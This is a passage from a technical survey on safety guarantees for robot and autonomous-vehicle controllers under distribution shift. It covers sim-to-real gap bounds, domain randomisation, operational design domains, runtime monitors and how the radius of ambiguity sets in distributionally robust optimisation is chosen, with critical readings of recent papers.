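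A controller designed for the model then treats g(x, u) as a bounded disturbance.

Sangeerth and colleagues' method compares a set of equations with a simulator, and their experiments involved no hardware. They assume that the simulator closely matches reality and leave measurements on real data to future work. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the method for simulators without randomness, makes the same assumption.

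In the Gazebo simulator, a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot reached a target among obstacles in all 1,000 runs from one starting position. With a controller based on the earlier version, it collided in 44. The stated guarantee is 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for a simulated pendulum. This guarantee applies to the average trajectory, so individual runs can still collide. For example, if the average path passes 20 cm from an obstacle, a run that strays 30 cm toward the obstacle will hit it.

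The proof also does not support the stated confidence level of 95.95%. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the sampling error at one grid point, but the controller needs the gap function to hold at all grid points simultaneously. The proof extends the bound from one point to all of them without lowering the confidence. Even for a single point, the variance bounds printed in the paper give a confidence of about 57%, so at least one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

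The published gap is about 11 cm per 0.01 s step, while the robot can drive at most 1 cm in that time. No controller could withstand an adversary that pushes the robot about eleven times as far as it can drive, so a worst-case guarantee with these numbers can't explain the 1,000 successes.

Applying the method to a real robot would take far more trials than Akella and colleagues' sampling requires. Covering the TurtleBot's positions and headings at the stated spacing takes nearly five million grid points. Running each of the 441 commands 1,000 times at every point would take about two trillion one-step trials, or almost 700 years of driving. A practical version would need shortcuts, such as assuming that the gap is the same everywhere on the floor.

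The Lipschitz constants are also hard to determine, because both the simulator and the real robot are unknown functions. Engineers can estimate a constant from the steepest slope between samples, but the function may be steeper somewhere they didn't sample, for instance where a wheel starts to slip. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) fits the gap with a neural network instead of a formula with a fixed shape. For a simulated robot with two position coordinates, the fitted gap was at most 0.11 m per step in one direction, but the Lipschitz allowance for unsampled states added about 0.20 m. Data collection and fitting took a day and a half.

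### Randomised simulators as an ambiguity set

In domain randomisation, engineers randomly vary mass, friction, motor strength and other simulator parameters, and train one controller on all the variants. They don't need to measure the gap between simulation and reality in advance. The variants form a physically meaningful ambiguity set, since each one is a possible robot. However, ordinary domain randomisation only requires the controller to be safe on average over this set.

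*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives an example in which the guarantee does not carry over even though every simulator variant is close to reality. Suppose a robot can choose between a fast and a slow action. In every simulator, the fast one leads to an unsafe state with probability 55% and the slow one with probability 50%. The real probabilities are 60% and 55%, and the safety limit is 55%. Training picks the fast action because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, but on the real robot that action exceeds the limit. Training tends to produce this outcome because a controller that maximises reward takes as much risk as the simulator allows.

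SPiDR, the method that the paper introduces, adds a penalty derived from a Wasserstein bound. Let C be a controller's expected total safety cost, in which a cost t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ. Let p(s, a) be the distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and let ξ stand for the randomised parameters. Then

$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,W_1\big(p_\xi(s,a),\,p_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big)\big],$$

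where the last average runs over the simulators and the states and actions that the controller visits in them. L is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost as a function of the state. The proof replaces simulated steps by real ones, one at a time, and each replacement changes the expected future cost by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small one-step errors matter a great deal, as they did for the growth of a radius in a feedback loop.

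The real distribution is unknown, so As and colleagues replace the distance to it with a measure of how much simulators' predictions differ. At each training step, they predict the next state with several randomised variants of the simulator and add the variance of the predictions, times a weight λ, to the safety cost. The controller learns to avoid states in which the predictions differ, such as a leg position from which a slightly heavier robot would stumble. Eight variants were enough in three simulated tasks and barely slowed training.

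SPiDR was tested on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per controller, and on a Unitree Go1 quadruped, with ten. The safety cost on the Go1 counted the steps in which a joint came too close to its limit. SPiDR kept the safety cost within budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real robots. SPiDR also reached the goal more reliably on the race car, because the controller trained with ordinary domain randomisation was less cautious and often overshot.

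As and colleagues also tried setting a stricter limit in simulation, as in the warehouse example. The real car exceeded its limit even with a simulated budget of zero, because training failed to find a controller that met that budget in simulation. A uniform margin adds the same extra caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds it only where the simulators' predictions differ.

These are good results, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. It requires a finite L, and none exists here because the Go1's safety cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint crosses its threshold, which makes the expected future cost jump too. The theorem that links the variance to the Wasserstein distance contains a sampling term that grows with the number of possible states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles.

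The weight λ was also tuned partly on the real robots. The procedure that As and colleagues recommend is to start with a large value and lower it on the hardware until the measured cost just meets the budget. The first deployment can be safe if the initial value is large enough, but choosing such a value requires knowledge of the particular system.

### When reality lies outside the family

Differences between simulators' predictions reflect only the uncertainty that engineers have built into the simulators. If the variants differ in mass but all assume rigid joints, their predictions for a robot with a loose knee may be similar but all wrong. In As and colleagues' theory, this error appears as a separate term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real dynamics and the average of the randomised ones. More simulation does not reduce this term, and measuring it requires real data.

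Widening the family of training simulators doesn't necessarily help. In a simulated version of the race-car task, As and colleagues trained on a simple car model and tested on one with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Ordinary domain randomisation broke the safety limit even after they quadrupled the range of the throttle parameter, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR met the limit, even though the training family left out the tyre forces. This is encouraging evidence that SPiDR can be robust to effects outside the family, but a different missing effect might not occur in states where the simulators disagree.

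Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, propose narrowing the family of environments during deployment. A neural network infers the kind of environment from the first real transitions, and the controller accepts more risk as the estimate becomes more accurate. This could reduce conservatism, since the controller no longer has to handle every variant at once. But the network is trained on simulated environments, so its estimate can look precise even when the real environment resembles none of them.

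### Testing a new controller on old recordings

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular controller that will run on a given robot. Their method, Dejavu, does not use the sim-to-real gap. It assumes that a safe controller is already running on the real system, and uses that controller's recorded runs to test a candidate trained in simulation before it runs there.

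The calculation resembles the weighting for covariate shift. If the candidate had a 55% chance of choosing a recorded action and the current controller had a 50% chance, the step gets a weight of 1.1. Multiplying the weights along a run and averaging the weighted costs over many runs gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's real cost. Tangri and Calliess put an upper confidence bound on this average that stays valid however often engineers check it, and they deploy the candidate once the bound falls below the limit. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more real data to pass, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

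The drawback is that the weights grow quickly. Fifty steps with a weight of 1.1 each multiply to about 117, so a single recorded run can dominate the average. The proof assumes a known upper limit on these products, and the amount of data needed grows with that limit. The method therefore suits small changes to a controller that already works and chooses its actions partly at random. It also assumes that the environment stays as it was during the recordings, so a new floor or a worn motor invalidates the test.

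Dejavu also accounts for repeated attempts, as when engineers test one controller after another until one passes. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers per robot. If ten inadequate controllers were each tested at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one passing by luck could be as high as 40%, although a check with 20,000 further simulations confirmed the controllers they chose. In its simplest form, Tangri and Calliess's rule keeps the total error allowance within 5% by assigning 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second, 0.42% to the third and so on.

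### Rendered images and learned simulators

All of these methods deal with gaps between simulated and real dynamics. A few hundred real measurements can be very informative there, because the state has few coordinates, distances between states have a physical meaning, and a robot can collect a new measurement every few seconds. A gap between rendered and real camera images is much harder to bound. As and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole using only small greyscale images, but the test images also came from a simulator, and only the dynamics changed.

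Engineers could rebuild real streets in a simulator and compare a detector's boxes on the rendered and the real images. If the boxes differ by at most 20 cm, the planner can add 20 cm of clearance. But extra clearance doesn't help if the detector finds a pedestrian in the rendered image and misses the same pedestrian in the real one. Showing that this happens in at most 0.1% of scenes takes about 3,000 independent real scenes in which it never happens. The same number of real scenes without any missed pedestrian would establish that limit without a simulator. The result is also hard to reuse, because a retrained detector may react to different flaws in the rendering. The 59-point loss of precision between simulated and real LiDAR scans shows how much such flaws can matter.

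Engineers can apply the same paired test to learned simulators, in which a neural network generates the next state or image, because the test compares only outputs. They have to keep the paired runs out of the simulator's training data, or the measured gap will be too small. The diffusion model that Rahaman and colleagues trained to generate prediction errors is a simple learned simulator. But they compared its output only with errors recorded in another simulator, so their experiment doesn't test the transfer from simulation to real traffic.

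## Can a specification of operating conditions bound the shift?

Engineers can also try to limit the shift in advance by restricting where and when the system may operate. For a car, these restrictions are called the operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the usual definition, from the engineering society SAE's standard J3016, which describes an ODD as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, place, time of day and traffic. An ODD seems to bound the shift without anyone having to measure it, because a car that drives only in conditions that engineers have tested should encounter a deployment distribution close to the nominal one.

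### What an ODD contains

ISO's standard 34503 (2023) divides operating conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, junctions and lane markings. Environmental conditions include weather, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. An ODD can include or exclude a condition, or make one depend on another. BSI's *PAS 1883:2020* (2020), an earlier British specification with the same three groups, gives the example of a car that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only at 40 mph in rain. BSI withdrew that version in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to using the ISO standard.

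*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines an operational design domain (ODD) for a self-parking car. It traces possible collisions to their causes and turns these into measurable attributes. For example, light rain means less than 0.25 cm per hour, and the densest class of fog means visibility below 60 m. A decision tree then refines the limits using simulated runs, but its published rules contradict each other. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour.

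ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the car will drive. A car whose ODD excludes snow may still serve a city where it snows. ISO adds that in practice no ODD definition covers everything that can occur in the target domain, so the car needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves its ODD.

### Conditions, frequencies and pixels

An operational design domain (ODD) limits which conditions may occur, but not how often each one occurs. If it allows driving by day and by night, the share of night driving can rise from 1% to 100% within the ODD. The ODD alone therefore gives no useful radius for a total variation ball. It does bound the Wasserstein distance for an attribute with numerical limits, but only by the width of the permitted range. If the ODD allows up to 10 mm of rain per hour, the guaranteed radius for rainfall is 10 mm per hour, which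 is large enough to cover a shift from dry test drives to maximum rain on every drive in operation.

An ODD also puts few limits on the pixels that reach a detector. Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD distribution, which describes weather, road features and traffic in human terms, from the sensor-data distribution of pixels or laser points. An ageing camera changes the sensor-data distribution even if the ODD distribution stays the same. Even a more detailed ODD can't fully specify the sensor data, because the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues therefore recommend using the ODD to plan data collection, and recording on real roads so that the data include details that nobody specified.

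Some objects that a vehicle will encounter don't exist yet when engineers write the ODD. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a detector trained on one of these datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. A planner that relies on this label may then expect the rider to move at walking pace.

### A bound for any mix of conditions

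Engineers can remove the problem of unknown frequencies by testing each condition separately. Divide the ODD into K cells, such as "rain by day", and let p_k be an upper bound on the failure rate in cell k. If a share q_k of deployment encounters falls in cell k, then

$$Q(\text{failure}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, Q(\text{failure}\mid k) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, p_k \;\le\; \max_k p_k ,$$

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The bound holds for every mix of cells. It is the limiting case of the earlier subpopulation model, with no minimum size for the subpopulation.

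For example, take an obstacle detector with three cells:

| Cell | Failure rate at most | Share in testing | Share in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 0.05% | 90% | 50% |
| Daylight, rain | 0.3% | 9% | 10% |
| Night, any weather | 2% | 1% | 40% |

The average is 0.09% when weighted by the test shares and 0.86% when weighted by the service shares, and no mix of conditions can raise it above 2%. If the operator removes night driving from the operational design domain (ODD), the bound falls to 0.3%. To guarantee 0.1%, the operator must restrict the car to daytime driving in dry conditions.

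The bound needs more test data than an overall average. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1% in all three cells at once, each cell needs about 4,100 trials without a failure, compared with 3,000 in total for a single average. An ODD with ten attributes at three levels each has 59,049 cells, and the same claim would take more than 800 million trials. Engineers therefore have to merge cells, which leaves more variation inside each one.

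Variation within a cell can break the guarantee. Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles on lit streets at night and 5% on unlit ones, and three quarters of the night tests took place on lit streets. The measured rate is then 2%, but it rises to 5% if all night driving in service is on unlit streets. Splitting the cell into lit and unlit streets solves this problem. For changes that nobody has listed, such as a scratched lens, one can put an ambiguity set inside each cell. With a total variation radius of ρ_k in cell k, the bound becomes the largest p_k + ρ_k over all cells. These radii don't have to cover changes in the mix of cells, which alone amounted to 0.39 in the earlier night-driving example, but the ODD doesn't determine how large they should be.

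Separate limits are especially important when a system combines several detections. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if its detector finds one in at least six. The safety target is at most two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Pai requires the detector to miss the sign in at most 10% of images and assumes that misses are independent and equally likely in every image. The system then misses the sign in about one in 20,000 operations, well within the target.

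Pai calls a careful description of the input distribution a key requirement when defining an ODD. A variation on this example shows why. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 5% of images in clear weather and 55% in fog, and fog affects 10% of taxi operations. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the system now fails in 53% of foggy operations and 5.3% of all operations, more than 250 times the target. If the 10% limit held separately in clear weather and in fog, with independent misses within each, the failure rate would be at most 0.005% for any mix of the two.

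### Shrinking the permitted environment

In these examples, people choose which conditions to exclude. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, automate the choice. A perception contract assigns to each true state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, a set of estimates that the perception module may return. The contract must satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in the permitted environment, the module's estimates lie in these sets.
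- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates from these sets the controller receives.

Wide sets make conformance easy and correctness hard. Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC, looks for a balance:

1. Sample states and environments, and fit sets that contain a chosen share of the module's estimates.
2. Compute every state the vehicle could reach if perception returned any estimate in those sets.
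3. If all these states are safe, return the contract and the permitted environment. If at some moment all the reachable states are unsafe, report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, divide the starting states into smaller groups, shrink the environment around a condition known to be safe, and repeat.

The algorithm was tested in simulation on an aircraft that lands using a camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The tests varied ambient light and sun angle for the aircraft, and fog and ambient light for the drone.

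| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of shrinking | 12 | 23 |
| Required conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Safe runs inside the permitted environment | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The algorithm excluded conditions that were mostly dangerous. For the aircraft, it also found a combination that an expert might have missed. At certain sun angles, landing was unreliable in near-normal ambient light because glare hid the markings the system uses to locate the runway. In dimmer light, the same sun angles helped landing. Separate limits on ambient light and sun angle couldn't describe this region, so an ODD would need a conditional rule.

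The safety proof requires every estimate to conform, but the data support only 90% conformance for the aircraft and 70% for the drone. In the 30 landings inside the permitted environment, 1.4% of estimates violated the contract, about 14 per landing. One landing left the computed reachable set but stayed safe. On their own, 30 safe landings show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The conformance figure is an average over the sampled states and environments, so it can fall when the mix of lighting changes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment.

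*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses perception contracts while the car is driving, instead of excluding more conditions. The true state is unknown, so the method works backwards from the perception module's estimate to the set of states that could have produced it. A neural network learns this set from data. If some states in the set are dangerous, the controller acts on the riskiest one. For instance, if the module estimates that the car ahead is 30 m away but the true distance could be between 20 and 35 m, the controller brakes as if the distance were 20 m.

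The test used 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the uncorrected system was unsafe. The correction made 33 of them safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. The paper attributes the 12 remaining failures to sets that didn't contain the true state. The method relies on experts to name the relevant environmental factors, so an unlisted factor can still cause an error that the sets don't cover.

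### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts can't always say in advance which combinations of conditions will occur. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operating states instead. Each recorded state x_i gets a bell-shaped function a_i(x) that equals 1 at x_i and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into one score,

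$$a(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - a_i(x)\big),$$

and a state belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. If two recorded states contribute 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conformal calibration on held-out states sets the threshold so that a new state from the same distribution falls outside the ODD with at most a chosen probability, such as 10%.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the correct ODD. They used 622,110 observed states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Of the validation states that the method accepted, more than 99% belonged to the known ODD. But at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the valid states for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings contained no states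 from large regions of the known ODD.

In another test, a region was removed from the vertical data to measure how often each method wrongly accepted states from it. The convex hull of the remaining data accepted 54.7% of them because it fills in holes, while the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's rate fell to 0.55% when it also received examples of states to exclude.

An ODD of this kind keeps a system away from conditions without evidence. However, Christensen and colleagues point out that it only marks where data are dense, so it includes dangerous conditions if the recordings contain them. They didn't test the method under distribution shift. The method also becomes unreliable when data are sparse. In a synthetic test with five attributes and a fixed threshold, the overlap between the derived and true ODDs was at most 3% of their combined volume with the default width of the functions,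 but up to 59% with a narrower one. Images have far more dimensions, so the method suits quantities such as altitude and speed better than pixels.

### Monitoring and missed detections

Every ODD-based guarantee needs a check that the vehicle is still inside its ODD. BSI's 2020 specification required automated vehicles to monitor the ODD attributes while driving. If conditions moved out of range, the vehicle could stop safely, switch to a reduced mode or ask a driver to take over. ISO's standard does not cover monitoring requirements. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's parking system feeds the measured conditions into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities. The network combines them with evidence about the data, the model and the tests to calculate how much to trust the obstacle detector at that moment.

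Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image resembles the training data, which measurements of rain and light don't show. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how engineers configured the training. A monitor that only compares images with the training data could miss this failure, because the sign appears in that data.

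One can include the monitor's errors in the guarantee. Let e be the share of encounters outside the tested conditions, m the probability that the monitor misses such an encounter, and f the failure rate of the fallback manoeuvre. Let p_in be the highest failure rate of any cell inside the ODD, including the risk from needless fallbacks. If every missed detection counts as a failure, then

$$Q(\text{failure}) \;\le\; (1-e)\,p_{\text{in}} + e\,\big[m + (1-m)f\big].$$

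With p_in = 0.3%, e = 1%, m = 5% and f = 1%, the bound is 0.36%. Without a monitor it would be 1.3%. But if 20% of encounters turn out to be outside the tested conditions, the bound with the monitor rises to 1.4%.

Engineers seldom know e, and it can change. They can avoid estimating it by treating everything outside the tested conditions as one more cell, with a failure rate of at most m + (1 − m)f. Here that limit is about 6%, so the guarantee for an unknown mix weakens from 0.3% to about 6%. Restoring 0.3% requires a monitor that misses at most 0.3% of unfamiliar encounters and a fallback that is just as reliable, which makes the monitor's task about as demanding as the detector's.

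A more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms. If it flags 5% of familiar encounters and 95% of unfamiliar ones, and 1% of encounters are unfamiliar, then 10,000 encounters produce 495 false alarms and 95 correct ones. A car that stopped at every alarm would usually stop unnecessarily, and stopping in traffic is itself risky.

Engineers estimate the miss rate m from test data, so the estimate depends on which unfamiliar inputs they chose. A monitor that catches 99% of foggy images may catch far fewer images from a failing camera, and engineers cannot sample from conditions that no one has thought of. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving systems that work as designed, therefore requires monitoring throughout operation to check the original risk estimates and find new risks as the world changes.

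## How should the radius be chosen and justified?

An ODD gives no radius for changes that nobody has listed, so engineers have to get that number from somewhere else. The radius has two jobs. In practice the ball usually surrounds the recorded data, $\hat P_n$, and by the triangle inequality

$$W_1(Q_{\text{dep}}, \hat P_n) \;\le\; W_1(P, \hat P_n) + W_1(Q_{\text{dep}}, P).$$

The term $W_1(P, \hat P_n)$ is the sampling error, which engineers can bound from the number of samples under stated conditions. The term $W_1(Q_{\text{dep}}, P)$ is the shift, which engineers cannot bound from nominal data alone, because the same data could precede a small shift or a large one.

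Most of the theory is about sampling error. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most existing bounds for distributionally robust optimisation require a radius that vanishes as the sample grows. Such a bound applies to the city where the data were collected, so it does not support a safety report's claim of protection in a new city.

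### Radii computed from the sample

A concentration bound limits how far n samples are likely to be from the distribution that produced them. For Wasserstein distances, these bounds are usually too large to use, because they have to hold for a very wide class of distributions and they shrink slowly in many dimensions. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, get a smaller radius by assuming that the true distribution belongs to a known family. They find the radius by simulation:

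1. Pick many members of the family.
2. From each member, draw many datasets of the size that the engineer has.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance from each dataset to the distribution that produced it, and find the distance that a chosen share of the datasets stay within.
4. Take the largest of these distances over all the members.

One example places fire stations in a city 10 units long and 1 unit wide, where incidents occur in three neighbouring zones, each 2 units long. With 100 recorded incidents and 70% confidence, the radius is 0.319. A standard concentration inequality would give a radius equal to the average distance between the empirical and true distributions, plus 0.47 to allow for an unlucky sample.

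The smaller radius can fail to cover a shift even within the assumed family, which lets each zone's share of incidents differ from one third by up to ten percentage points. If the shares start equal and a tenth of all incidents move from the left zone to the right one, the new distribution still belongs to the family, but it is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 away from the old one, which is more than the radius.

When the ball is centered on a predictive model instead of data, the radius also has to cover the model's own error. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) shows that more data may not reduce this error. If the true distribution has a heavy tail and engineers keep refitting a Gaussian model, the fit settles at some distance from the true distribution, and every valid ball around it needs at least that radius.

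Zhou and colleagues remove this floor by keeping the model and learning a correction from held-out outcomes. If the model is right, 10% of outcomes fall in the top 10% of its predicted distribution. If 20% do, the correction moves probability into the upper tail. They apply the correction to every distribution in the ball, and prove that the corrected set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α if the radius before correction is

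$$\varepsilon = \Delta\left[\,r_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\,\right].$$

Here Δ is the range of possible outcomes, m is the number of scenarios simulated from the model, and r_n is a bound on the error of the learned correction that holds with probability 1 − α/2. In the application to power cuts, durations are capped at 48 hours. At 90% confidence, 1,000 scenarios contribute 2.1 hours to the radius, and an r_n of 0.05 would contribute another 2.4 hours. Both terms shrink to zero with more scenarios and more calibration data. The theorem assumes that the calibration cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the next outcome, so this radius includes no allowance for a future shift.

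### Cross-validation and learned radii

In cross-validation, engineers try several radii and keep the one whose decisions have the lowest loss on held-out data. This is a sensible way to tune performance, but it provides no evidence about shift, because the held-out data come from the nominal distribution. Without a shift, robustness beyond what sampling error requires only increases the loss, so with plenty of data, cross-validation tends to choose a radius close to zero, whatever the deployment conditions will be.

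Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warns that a radius tuned for average validation loss can fail when conditions change. Guo instead trains a neural network to choose a new radius every day for a portfolio of 20 American shares. The radius is meant to contain the next day's scaled forecast error 90% of the time. On the 515 test days, all after the training period, it did so only 75.5% of the time.

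Guo attributes the shortfall to parts of the method that trade coverage for returns and a smaller radius. The paper's tests give this explanation little support, since coverage was 75.3% without the penalty on large radii and 75.0% without the fine-tuning for returns. Overfitting or a change in the market between training and testing could also be responsible. When Guo removed the term that rewards coverage, the radius collapsed and coverage fell to zero, so good decisions on past data did not by themselves produce an adequate radius.

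### Difficult regions in the existing data

Cauchois and colleagues try to estimate the radius needed for future shift. They reason that future data may differ from the whole dataset as much as parts of that dataset already do. To set the radius for a 95% prediction set, they search for parts with low coverage:

1. Draw a random direction in the space of inputs and sort the calibration cases along it.
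2. Among all slices that contain at least a given share of the cases, such as a third, find the one with the lowest coverage.
3. Raise the threshold until even that slice has 95% coverage.
4. Repeat this for many directions (5,000 in one experiment) and choose a threshold that is high enough for most of them, such as 95%.
5. Convert the threshold into the largest radius whose worst-case quantile doesn't exceed it.

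For example, if the threshold is the 97.3% quantile, the chi-squared radius is 0.01. A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which the scores rise most, and searches only that direction.

The resulting radius is another way of expressing the threshold, and the search also considered shifts outside the ball of that radius. Restricting the data to a third of the cases is a shift with a chi-squared divergence of 1, a hundred times the radius in this example. The threshold protects that third because the search checked it directly.

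In a synthetic test with ten inputs, Cauchois and colleagues moved the mean of one input by two standard deviations. Ordinary intervals lost much of their coverage as the prediction model got worse, while intervals with the estimated radius kept 95% coverage over a fairly wide range of model errors. On the rebuilt image test sets, three versions of the search gave similar coverage. This is encouraging because the search considers only subsets of the existing data, with p(y|x) unchanged, and the real shifts probably didn't have that form.

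Cauchois and colleagues call their method "well-motivated, but still heuristic", and say that the right level of robustness is perhaps the most glaring open question. The method can't account for conditions missing from the data. If a car's test images were all taken in daytime, no direction of variation in them corresponds to the change from day to night, so the estimated radius is the same whether or not the car will drive at night.

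### Past shifts and expert ranges

Shifts between real places are better evidence about deployment. Suppose a company tested its detector in one city and then measured the shift from that city to each of K others. If the next city is exchangeable with those K, the shift to it exceeds the largest of those K shifts with probability at most 1/(K + 1). This bound is 20% for K = 4 and 5% for K = 19. The argument is the same as in conformal prediction, but with cities in place of images, so ten million images from four cities still count as four cases.

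The assumption fails if the company started with the easiest cities, as a cautious company would. It is even less plausible for shifts between years, because a new kind of vehicle can appear in every city at once. Each measured shift must also be an upper bound on the true shift, which is hard to obtain for images. If the company has labelled outcomes from all nineteen cities, it can avoid bounding the shifts by comparing failure rates directly. Apart from sampling error, the highest rate so far bounds the next city's rate with probability 95%, and no ambiguity set is needed. A radius is still useful for a new detector that nobody has tested in those cities.

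In the power-cut application, Zhou and colleagues fitted a model to data from 2014–2016 and, from January 2017, made a new decision every month. They scaled the radius to reach 90% coverage over the preceding 12 months. With the original, uncorrected model, decisions became more and more conservative. With the learned correction, regret (the extra cost compared with perfect foresight) was lower and more stable for most of the period. Low regret doesn't show that the set contained the true distribution, and a radius based on the last 12 months can respond to a sudden change only after it has happened.

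Expert judgement can cover changes that haven't happened yet. Sun and colleagues' method for mixed-feature regression takes an expert's range for the change in each feature, and the probability that the change stays within it, and converts them into transport costs. Engineers can check these ranges after deployment. Suppose an expert gave 80% ranges for ten independent features, and only four of the changes stayed within them. If the ranges were right, the probability of four or fewer doing so would be 0.6%. But a useful record takes several deployments to build, and it covers only the features the expert thought of.

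### Radii that are too small or too large

Li and colleagues study what happens when engineers get the radius wrong. They compare distributionally robust optimisation with robust satisficing, a method that starts from an acceptable cost τ instead of a radius. It chooses the decision with the smallest k for which

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}] \;\le\; \tau + k\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n) \quad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

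The number k limits how fast the loss can rise as the distribution moves away from the data. This guarantee has no boundary at which it changes form, whereas the bound for a robust decision is constant inside the ball and rises outside it.

In the simplest example, the cost has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ball of radius 0.5 bounds the added cost by 0.5 for shifts up to 0.5, and by the size of the shift beyond that. Satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 bounds the added cost by 0.6 plus 0.4 times the shift. The ball gives the lower bound for shifts below 1, and satisficing gives the lower bound for shifts above 1. For a shift of 2, the bound is 1.4 with satisficing and 2 with the ball.

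Li and colleagues also prove a condition under which satisficing is less sensitive to the shift. If k is 0.4 times the Lipschitz constant, the condition holds when the assumed shift is at most 60% of the real one. When the assumed shift is too large, the theory doesn't determine which method is better.

They tested both methods on ten shops that order stock in advance and pay 30 per unit for emergency orders. Demand then rose in a known pattern, but the methods received the wrong size for the rise. When the assumed rise was far too small, satisficing had the lower cost of the two, and both generally did better than ordinary optimisation. When the assumed rise was too large, the result depended on the price of advance orders:

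- At 5 per unit, the robust method ordered so much stock that it did substantially worse than satisficing and even ordinary optimisation.
- At 20 per unit, the robust method ordered more cautiously and could do better than satisficing.

In a separate inventory test with two products, Li and colleagues gave the methods the size of the shift but not its direction. The robust method did better overall, and satisficing did worse than ordinary optimisation. Satisficing is therefore not a general remedy for an unknown radius. Choosing τ also requires information about the shift, and in these experiments Li and colleagues derived it from the same assumed shift as the radius.

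### The largest tolerable radius

Engineers can also start from the requirement, calculate the largest radius at which it still holds, and then argue that real shifts are smaller. For total variation, this radius is the limit on the failure probability minus the nominal failure probability p. If p = 0.5% and the limit is 2%, the requirement holds for any radius ρ up to 1.5%. For the same p and limit, the largest radius is 0.023 for chi-squared and 0.013 for Kullback-Leibler.

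For a Wasserstein ball, the largest radius is the transport budget just large enough to reach the limit. In the earlier example with 100 recorded encounters and a 2% limit on collisions, this is the 1.8 cm needed to move the two closest pedestrians into the car's path.

This calculation also shows that further testing can help only a little. About 600 trials without a failure are enough to show p ≤ 0.5%, which makes the tolerable total variation radius 1.5%. Even unlimited trials without a failure would raise that radius only to 2%.

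Suyash Gupta and Dominik Rothenhäusler turned the reverse question into a general measure in *The s-value* (2021). They find the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence D at which a statistical conclusion changes, and report e^(−D) as a stability value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means a tiny shift can change the conclusion. In the example with the 2% limit, the value is e^(−0.013) = 0.987, so the guarantee is fragile.

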